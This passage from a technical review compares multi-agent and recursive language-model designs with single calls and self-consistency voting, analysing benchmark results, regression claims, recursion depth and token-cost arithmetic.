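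These differences make the losses more convincing and the gains less so. On PlanCraft, the split systems failed more often even though they probably used more tokens. On Finance Agent, part of the 80.8% gain may come from the extra tokens and rounds, since the single agent never got as many. Tran and Kiela also matched only reasoning tokens, so their teams would have had the same hidden advantage, yet a single agent did as well or better.

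### What 17.2 times the errors means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how far individual agents' mistakes spread and how much extra work results. They don't compare numbers of wrong answers. On average, the independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, only 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%. The centralized system failed 53.7%, about the same as the single agent.

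Checks by a central orchestrator reduced some kinds of mistakes. Agents forgot established facts in 8.3% of cases with these checks and in 15.8% to 25.2% without them. But more coordination also created new failures. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of centralized runs and 12.4% of hybrid ones.

The independent design is also an unusually weak form of parallel work because it has no step for choosing among the three outputs. A majority vote over the same three attempts would discard some mistakes.

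### Does splitting stop helping above 45%?

One of the study's main claims is that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. One term multiplies the single agent's score by (the logarithm of) the number of agents. Its coefficient is -0.236, so the better the single agent does, the less extra agents help. Agents have a separate positive coefficient of 0.040, and the two effects cancel at

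0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

standard deviations above the average single-agent score, which is about 45%.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from -0.074 to 0.155, so the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the -0.236 coefficient were exact. The -0.236 coefficient is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers either allow for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105) or correct for testing 19 coefficients (p = 0.084).

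Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this effect their most robust finding. The p-values they cite for it are for a different coefficient, the one on the single agent's score alone. That coefficient is positive, which shows that all designs tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, but not that extra agents stop helping.

The raw scores support a looser version of the claim. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in its best team, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and at most 70% in a team. By the researchers' count, the 45% rule held for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each score is based on 20 tasks, with a typical margin of 20 points either way. A single agent that scores low through bad luck can seem to benefit from a team, and taking the best of four team scores makes a lucky result more likely. The averages in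 the benchmark table also include exceptions on both sides of 45%. Debate helped slightly on Workbench, where the single agent reached 62.9%, and an orchestrator lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent reached 34.4%.

The regression explains only 37.3% of the variance in success on configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version with just the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add very little.

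The regression does better at ranking designs. It picks the best one for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those configurations come from the same benchmarks and models as the rest. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), the regression ranked the hybrid design first every time and predicted a 56% success rate for it. The hybrid systems scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralized or decentralized team did better for all three models.

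### Five samples and a vote against automated teams

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* measures compute as the total price of the tokens each system uses. Its baseline is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five chains of thought. The paper compares this with six frameworks that automatically design a team of agents, either separately for each question or beforehand, through a search on practice questions. The frameworks' costs include that search.

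The table shows the results for GPT-5. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE-Maths contains very hard mathematics problems. The last row is a task the researchers built to suit teams, with tables of share prices and lists of trades.

| Test | One chain of thought | Self-consistency | Best-scoring framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
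| HLE-Maths | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |
| Share-price tables | 48.5%, $147 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 |

Self-consistency matched or beat the frameworks in almost every comparison, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the frameworks MAS-Zero and ADAS cost $637 and $832 and scored slightly lower. Three other frameworks cost between $38 and $42 on the same test, a little less than self-consistency, and scored between 82.3% and 87.0%, so at similar cost they roughly tied or lost. These figures slightly favor self-consistency, because the researchers report its best observed score. A single chain of thought was almost as accurate as self-consistency on GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus for less than a fifth of the cost, so voting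 wasn't always worth the money either.

HLE-Maths is the exception. The framework MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, compared with 33.9% for $116 with self-consistency. That 3.7-point gap is about six of the 168 problems. DyLAN scored 35.5% at almost exactly the baseline's cost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one framework scored 34.5%, compared with 26.2% for self-consistency, but in a single run.

The researchers then examined what the teams did. In DyLAN, the agents agreed unanimously at once in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. AFlow searches for good workflows, and half of the 14 it chose ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency with fewer samples. MAS-Zero builds new teams over five rounds and lets a verifier choose among all the results. The verifier chose an answer from those later rounds less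 than 15% of the time, so most of the compute went to work that didn't affect the outcome.

### A split that won at nearly equal cost

The share-price task shows that a gain can remain when compute is equal. Each of its 588 problems gives daily prices for several companies over 30 days and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor has one unfinished trade in the same share. The model must find the dates on which each investor could have completed that trade and reached a target profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date.

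The researchers designed a split for this task by hand:

1. A model call reads the question and lists the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing a winner.
2. For each investor, an extractor call finds the relevant trades and prices.
3. A calculator call gets only those extracts and works out the profit so far and the price the last trade needs.
4. Ordinary Python code runs the investors in parallel and makes the final comparison.

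| Model | Self-consistency | Expert split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $169.50 | 22.6%, $245.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, $14.60 | 36.1%, $5.19 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478.40 | 96.5%, $554.82 |

GPT-5 gained almost 40 points while costing 16% more, and GPT-OSS-120B gained ten points while costing about a third as much. Extra compute can't explain either result. GPT-4o gained nothing because it kept making mistakes when looking up prices and calculating.

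The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separate calls, because the split system also had a procedure written by people who knew the structure of the task and code that made the final comparison without errors. The single agent had neither. A single call with the same procedure and a Python tool might have closed much of the gap, but the researchers didn't test this. Context length is unlikely to explain the gap, since the prompts averaged only about 4,300 tokens. Santos's tax study has a similar problem, because a larger prompt budget could explain the two-worker design's lead.

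### What separates wins from losses

The tasks where split designs won all have independent parts. Workers can separately research the board members of different companies, a firm's filings and its news coverage, or the trades of different investors, without knowing what the others found. In PlanCraft, every action changes the state that the next one depends on. Software repairs fall in between, and the split designs lost slightly on them.

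Where to divide the work matters as much as whether to divide it. Anthropic advises dividing it by the context each agent needs, not by type of work, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one of its experiments, a team of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

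Anthropic recommends specialised workers when one agent has more than about 20 tools, because it starts to choose the wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues conclude that teams perform worse on tasks with many tools. Their experiment doesn't test Anthropic's advice, because every design had the same tools and no worker got a smaller set of its own. Their regression is also weak support for their own conclusion. The coefficient on efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative, and the single agent is the most efficient design, so read literally, the regression favours teams when there are many tools.

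Anchan and Sen discuss a theorem by Tang and colleagues that the relative advantage of several agents over one grows without limit as a task gets longer. The theorem assumes that N agents attempt each step and that a selector picks the right answer if any of them has it. Anchan and Sen point out that the team makes N calls for each call by the single agent.

Much of the advantage can come from extra compute. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step takes one call that independently succeeds 90% of the time. A single agent completes the task 35% of the time. Using three agents per step and a perfect selector to choose among their answers raises this to 99%, but takes 30 calls instead of ten. With 30 calls, the single agent could attempt the whole task three times, and a perfect selector would find a correct attempt 72% of the time. In this example, the extra calls account for 37 of the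 64 percentage points gained, and selecting after every step instead of only at the end accounts for the other 27.

The order reverses if the selector recognises a right answer only 95% of the time. The team then succeeds 59% of the time and the three complete runs 69%, because the team relies on the selector ten times and the complete runs only once. Splitting can therefore make better use of the same compute when code can reliably check each piece, such as a price or a date. When the selector is another model call that can make mistakes, it may be better to repeat the whole task.

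### Do stronger models gain less from splitting?

The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that weaker models gained the most from teams on software repairs and strong ones did slightly worse. The newer models they tested show the same tendency on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2, the best of the three alone, rose only from 45% to 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

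On the share-price task, the strongest model gained the most and the weakest gained nothing. The gains on HLE-Maths also appeared only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's BrowseComp scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most points, but Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the four models, had the largest proportional reduction in failures. These scores don't show a clear trend, because the teams' designs and token use may have changed between models.

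Both patterns make sense if the gain depends on how much better a model does one piece than the whole task. Suppose a share-price problem has six investors and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each investor right 75% of the time, it solves 18% of the problems, however well the program divides them. At 99% per investor, it solves 94%. A weak model gains little from splitting because it fails on the pieces, and a very strong one gains little because it can already do the whole task. Splitting helps most when the model can do each piece but not all of them together.

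Anthropic's research system put the stronger model in charge of weaker workers. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement and its reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, using a strong and a weak model from each of the three companies. A weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five points higher for all three companies, so the workers' quality mattered more than the orchestrator's in this test. Neither arrangement did as well as a team made up entirely of the strong model.

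Better models therefore change which tasks are worth splitting. GPT-5's successors may need only one call for a task that GPT-5 had to split, and splitting becomes possible for longer tasks whose pieces were too hard for GPT-5.

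## How cost grows with the number and depth of calls

Splitting a task may not be worth the extra cost even when it makes the result more reliable. The 26-call tree for the bus report cost 4.4 times as much as the single call, and a finer split would cost more. A third level of planner calls that cut each of the sixteen pieces into four would bring the tree to 106 calls. Every call carries the 1,500-token brief, so the copies of the brief would grow from 39,000 to 159,000 tokens. The output would grow much less, because the leaf calls would still write 8,000 tokens in total and the new merge calls would rewrite those tokens only once more.

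Costs rise differently in a chain, where each step reads everything the earlier steps produced. If the task takes q tokens and each of n steps adds a result of r tokens, the total input is

n × q + r × n(n - 1)/2.

If each step's input includes a 500-token task and all earlier 300-token results, a chain of five steps uses 5,500 input tokens in total, ten steps use 18,500 and twenty use 67,000. Doubling the length of a long chain nearly quadruples its input, unless the program passes on only the results that each step needs.

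### Six methods on an older model

Liu and colleagues, who sorted the common methods by their number of calls and the shape of their plans, also measured each method's token use with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. The table gives scores and average tokens per problem on three of their test sets: school mathematics, short Python functions, and stories that must include the answers to five trivia questions.

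| Method | School mathematics | Python functions | Trivia stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8, 106 tokens | 83.6, 328 tokens | 46.5, 497 tokens |
| Chain of thought | 93.5, 396 | 86.2, 725 | 49.6, 591 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.1, 468 | 84.5, 767 | 48.8, 740 |
| ReAct | 91.6, 2,700 | 89.9, 3,422 | 61.5, 3,552 |
| Plan-and-execute, in sequence | 92.5, 2,443 | 82.5, 7,887 | 62.5, 8,630 |
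| Plan-and-execute, parallel branches | 90.8, 1,943 | 84.3, 3,857 | 64.3, 3,432 |

The first three methods make one call and the others make several. On school mathematics, every multi-call method used at least four times as many tokens as chain of thought and scored lower. On the Python functions, the parallel plan did about as well as a direct answer but used twelve times as many tokens. Splitting gave a large gain only on the trivia stories, where it scored almost 18 points higher than a direct answer and used seven times as many tokens.

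That gain is weak evidence of better writing, because the score is the share of trivia answers that appear in the story. A separate call for each group of questions could raise it without improving the writing. On ten open-ended writing tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored out of 10, the parallel plan got 8.53, and plan-and-solve got 8.47 with about a sixth of the tokens.

Across all six test sets, the parallel plan used four to seven times as many tokens as the one-call method that used the most. The sequential plan used five to twenty times as many. Its ratio was highest on stories with ten trivia questions, where it made 8.4 calls on average and the parallel plan made 4.0.

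Liu and colleagues also varied the planner and worker models separately, using three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 in each role. On competition mathematics, a larger worker raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a weak orchestrator with strong workers beats a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Models trained to reason were better workers at every size, but the largest wrote more invalid plans than the ordinary model of the same size.

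### A selector that starts cheap

Since no method was best everywhere, Liu and colleagues built a selector called Select-Then-Decompose. In one call, the model picks one of the six methods according to whether the task needs strict logic, repeated correction or broad exploration. After the program runs that method, the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1 in another call, and the program accepts the answer at 0.7 or above. Otherwise the program tries again, up to three times, first with a direct answer, then with a random one-call method, then with a random multi-call method.

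The next table compares the selector with the best single method on each test set. The scores come from the researchers' raw data and differ slightly from the averages above.

| Test set | Best single method | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.2, 396 tokens | 93.6, 517 tokens |
| Competition mathematics | 52.1, 10,521 | 52.4, 2,560 |
| Python functions | 90.1, 3,422 | 88.6, 846 |
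| Questions across documents | 65.5, 6,600 | 65.3, 1,640 |
| Stories, five trivia questions | 64.6, 3,432 | 59.2, 2,903 |
| Stories, ten trivia questions | 64.1, 6,596 | 55.7, 1,462 |

On three of the six sets, the selector roughly matched the best method while using a quarter of the tokens. It did worst on the stories, where splitting helped most. About 85% of its final answers came from one-call methods, so most of the token savings come from not splitting tasks.

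The check is the weak part, because a model judges the answer without testing it. The selector did badly where one-call answers were often wrong but presumably looked complete. The retry order is also odd, because after a chain of thought fails, the program falls back on a direct answer, which is usually worse. Even so, removing the check lowered the score on Python functions from 88.6 to 86.0 and saved only about 90 tokens per problem.

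### Keeping a long input outside the context

Many requests come with far more text than the bus report's brief, and most of the compute then goes to reading it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to keep such an input out of the model's context.

A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model gets only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search the text or split it, and that code can call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop. Long results stay in variables and don't fill the context, because the session returns only the beginning of whatever the code prints. The run ends when the model marks a value as the final answer.

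One of their tests, OOLONG, shows why model calls inside code are useful. The input is a list of a few thousand general-knowledge questions, and the task might be to decide whether more of them ask for a number or for a description. Code can't judge what a question asks for, and a model that reads the whole list at once miscounts. The recursive system splits the list into batches, has a model call label the questions in each batch, and counts the labels in code.

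Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls below the main model. At depth 0, the main model can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, its code can make ordinary model calls, and at depth 2, the models it calls can also run code and make their own calls. The table shows scores and average cost per task for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini used for sub-calls. The figures come from the paper's 2026 revision.

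| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Web research (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 24.0, $0.13 | 0 | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
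| Depth 2 | 66.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.55 | 56.5, $1.10 | 65.5, $0.33 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

The ordinary call is a fair comparison only in the last two columns, because some of the code repositories and all of the web collections were too long for GPT-5's context window. Its 24% on four-option questions is about what guessing would give. On OOLONG, one level of recursion gained 12 points at three times the cost. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer is a long list of pairs of users, the ordinary call failed almost completely, and recursion reached 58.0 at twice the cost. Deeper recursion improved the OOLONG-Pairs score, and even the deepest setting cost less than code alone.

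Recursive runs vary widely in cost. The median recursive run cost less than the median ordinary call, but a few very long runs pushed the average above it. In one run with the open model Qwen3-Coder, the system had a finished list of pairs after its first step. It then rechecked the list, regenerated it several times with new sub-calls, and returned a different, wrong answer. The run cost $1.12, compared with about $0.05 for an ordinary call on the same kind of task.

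Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG also fell with deeper recursion, from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, while the average cost rose from $0.61 to $1.03. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the code it wrote, which become more frequent when the sub-calls write code too.

### Is it the recursion that helps?

A system that can search a long text with code may not need to call a model on pieces of the text. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) ran the method of Zhang and colleagues with and without sub-calls, on the same models and three of the same test sets. The table compares the two groups' results. Each cell gives the score with code alone, then with one level of sub-calls.

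| Test and model | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions about code, GPT-5 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 65.2 → 59.5 |
| Questions about code, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 → 56.0 | 53.8 → 59.8 |
| Web research, GPT-5 | 88.0 → 91.3 | 89.7 → 86.0 |
| Web research, Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 → 44.7 | 36.3 → 37.1 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 36.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 53.0 |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 → 48.0 | 39.1 → 45.7 |

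The two groups disagree about the direction of the effect in the first four rows, so those differences are probably noise. The code questions and OOLONG have only 50 tasks each, so each task is worth two points. Both groups found that sub-calls help on OOLONG, the only one of the three tests in which nearly every line needs a judgment that code can't make.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the gains. Their system runs eight attempts, keeps those that agree on the most common answer, and picks among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. It beat the ordinary recursive method on every test, by as much as 22 points. But the recursive method makes only one attempt, and the researchers matched running time rather than tokens, so part of the lead may come from extra compute.

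### From 3.6 to 344.5 seconds

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a second level of recursion. He tested the models on OOLONG and on a simple search for one phrase in a long unrelated text. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test and model | Ordinary call | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
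| Search, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Search, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The second level never helped and took much longer. On the search task, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds with an ordinary call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. The first level multiplied the time by about 25 and the second by about four, though the second added more seconds (about 255, compared with 86). Token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, which Wang attributes partly to runs that stopped early.

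The logs contain some strange failures. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python instead of the answer. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek printed its counting step by step for more than twelve minutes.

This is a small test, with 20 questions per condition and a single run. DeepSeek's score of 0 on OOLONG is misleading because the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so much of its gain at depth 1 may come from better formatting. The times also depend on the software. Zhang and colleagues' program makes its sub-calls one after another, and they expect parallel calls to be much faster. The result for Kimi K2 is harder to attribute to these limitations. It could already do the task with the whole list in its context, but it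 lost more than 26 points when it had to work through code.

### Training models to call themselves

None of these models had been trained to work this way, so they had to rely on instructions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 1,000 recorded runs by a larger model. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

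*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) builds the recursion into the model's output instead of using Python. The model writes a marker to open a sub-task in a fresh context, solves it there, and returns only the answer to the context above. The paper proves that if each context may hold S tokens, such a model can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S, whereas a model with one growing context would need a context of exponential length. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, a call that has to move 20 disks needs to store little more than the number of disks and the pegs, but the calls below it make over a million moves. The theorem limits the size of each context but not the number of calls, so it shows what is possible when total compute is unlimited.

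In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on isolated sub-tasks also produces a better model. They trained two small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. One learned from complete written-out calculations, while the other learned from the same calculations but saw only the sub-problem it was solving at each step.

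The recursive model and the ordinary model were both almost perfect on calculations like those in training. On calculations between one and a half and two times the longest training length, the recursive model got 99.6% right and the ordinary model got 14.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The ordinary model had learned shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to equal the answer in short examples. The recursive model's input did not include such numbers. On calculations more than five times the training length, the recursive model still got 76.4% right.

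These networks have six layers and do only toy arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would behave. The training data also gives the recursive model every split. The experiment still suggests that some of the problems in Wang's logs come from using models not trained for recursion, and that the cost calculation could be different for models that were.

### Eight agents, but a rising bill

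Adding parallel agents can also increase the number of tokens each agent uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave teams of 1 to 32 Kimi K2 agents eight web-development tasks, such as building an online shop or a library system. On most tasks, tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose.

That number is easy to misread, because the user pays for all the agents together, and total tokens rose with every increase in team size. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose planning a project takes 64,000 tokens regardless of team size, each agent uses 4,000 tokens for its own work, and coordination uses 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents.

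| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| 4 | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 384,000 | 24,000 |
| 32 | 1,216,000 | 38,000 |

Tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents only because the fixed token overhead is spread over more of them. The eight-agent team still costs more than twice as much as one agent. The extra money would be worth spending if the team did better or faster work, but Wu and colleagues compared quality only between frameworks, not between team sizes.

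Their comparison of frameworks also shows that the number of calls is a poor measure of compute use. Their own system, in which a coordinator directs specialised agents, made 10 calls per project, while the older framework MetaGPT made 15. But their system used four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896) because each call generated more text. It also completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. In a comparison with the coding agent Claude Code, it completed 85.7% of the functions to Claude Code's 82.0%, using about the same number of tokens and a third more time. That comparison covers five projects, and for one of them the reported count is an implausible 1,174 tokens for both systems, for programs of roughly 900 and 1,100 lines.

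### When a tree is worth its price

Whether extra cost is worthwhile depends mainly on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a single call costs one unit and succeeds 50% of the time, while a tree of calls costs four units and succeeds 64% of the time. That fourfold increase is near the low end of the three to ten times that Anthropic reports.

If failures can be detected, for example because the output is code with reliable tests, the program can rerun the single call until it succeeds. This takes two attempts on average, so a success uses 1/0.5 = 2 units, compared with 4/0.64 = 6.25 units for the tree. The four units used by one run of the tree are enough for four single calls, at least one of which succeeds 94% of the time.

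This assumes that repeated attempts at a task succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the single call always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Rerunning it is then useless, and reaching 64% requires a tree that solves all the easy tasks and 28% of the hard ones. But the program can still try the single call first and use the tree only after a failure, which reaches the same 64% for 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 units per task, a quarter less than always using the tree.

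A person's time spent checking the output can also cost far more than the model. Reading the 8,000-token bus report takes about 22 minutes. At $30 an hour that is $11, or about 33 times the 33 cents for the single call. With checking included, a success costs 34/0.5 = 68 units from the single call and 37/0.64 = 58 from the tree. The tree is now cheaper because the reader spends less time on failures.

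If nobody can detect a failure, the user takes whatever comes out. Let a right answer be worth V units and a wrong one nothing. The single call is worth 0.5V - 1 on average and the tree 0.64V - 4, so the tree pays when 0.14V is more than 3, or when

V > 3/0.14 ≈ 21.

The extra cost is justified only if a right answer is worth more than about 21 single calls. If a wrong answer also does harm, the value of avoiding that harm counts towards the 21. The threshold is the extra cost divided by the gain in the chance of success, so a gain of 7 percentage points instead of 14 would double the threshold.

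At the bus report's prices, 21 single calls cost about $7, which is very little for a decision about a fleet. The four-to-one ratio hardly matters for such work, and the open question is whether the 14-point difference is real. But the same ratio makes the tree too expensive for a service that answers millions of questions worth a few cents each.

In a middle case, nobody can check an answer but answers can be compared. Four single calls use as much compute as the tree. If wrong answers never match each other, a vote that picks the most common answer is right 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the tree. If all the wrong answers are the same, the vote is right only 50% of the time. For short answers, a vote is therefore the first alternative to compare with a tree that uses the same compute. Voting doesn't help with reports, because they hardly ever match.

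### Ways to spend less

Splitting a task only on failure gives a saving of a quarter in the calculation above, and Liu and colleagues' selector saved about three quarters of the tokens on three test sets. A method called ADaPT gives each sub-task, at every level, to a worker first and splits it only if the worker fails. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ADaPT with GPT-5.6 Luna on difficult tasks that involve 457 software tools. It completed 46.7% of the tasks, fewer than the 51.3% completed by a ReAct agent that did not split them.

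Mao and colleagues' own system completed 69.3% of tasks. It arranges tools in a hierarchy by function and splits each task according to what the tools can do. With the kind of fixed, preselected tool list the other methods had, it scored 51.3%, the same as the unsplit agent. So recursion alone didn't help, and the improvement came from letting the system search for tools as it worked. Searching takes extra model calls and time. Storing the results avoids repeated searches but makes the context longer.

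Zhang and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 mini, for leaf calls and judged it a good balance of cost and ability, but the evidence on workers and planners weighs against this choice. The two are consistent if small models are good enough for easy pieces, such as labelling a batch of trivia questions, but not for competition problems. The saving also depends on how much of the total cost comes from leaf calls. In the bus example they account for about a third, so a leaf model at a tenth of the price lowers the total only from 4.4 to 3.0 times the cost of the single call.

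**Joining the outputs by code** removes the merge calls, which cost more than the leaves, so the cheaper leaf model saves a much larger share of the total. With both changes, the bus tree costs about half as much as the single call, although no call then checks whether the sections agree. Joining by code works best when the result is a list or a total. In the OOLONG-Pairs run described earlier, 131 users met the condition, and two short loops produced all 8,515 pairs, which a model would otherwise have had to write out.

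Caching the shared brief cut the cost of the code-joined tree from 1.9 to 1.2 times that of the single call. The discount applies only to opening text that is identical across calls, so the brief has to come first and the sub-task last. Passing on less text can save even more, as it did for the ledger workers in Anchan and Sen's test, which read a tenth as many input tokens as the single agent.

A few runaway runs account for much of a recursive system's average cost, so a limit on calls or time can save money without affecting the typical run. Zhang and colleagues recommend a timeout. They also had to add a line to Qwen3-Coder's instructions warning it against too many sub-calls, because without that warning the model made thousands of them for basic tasks.
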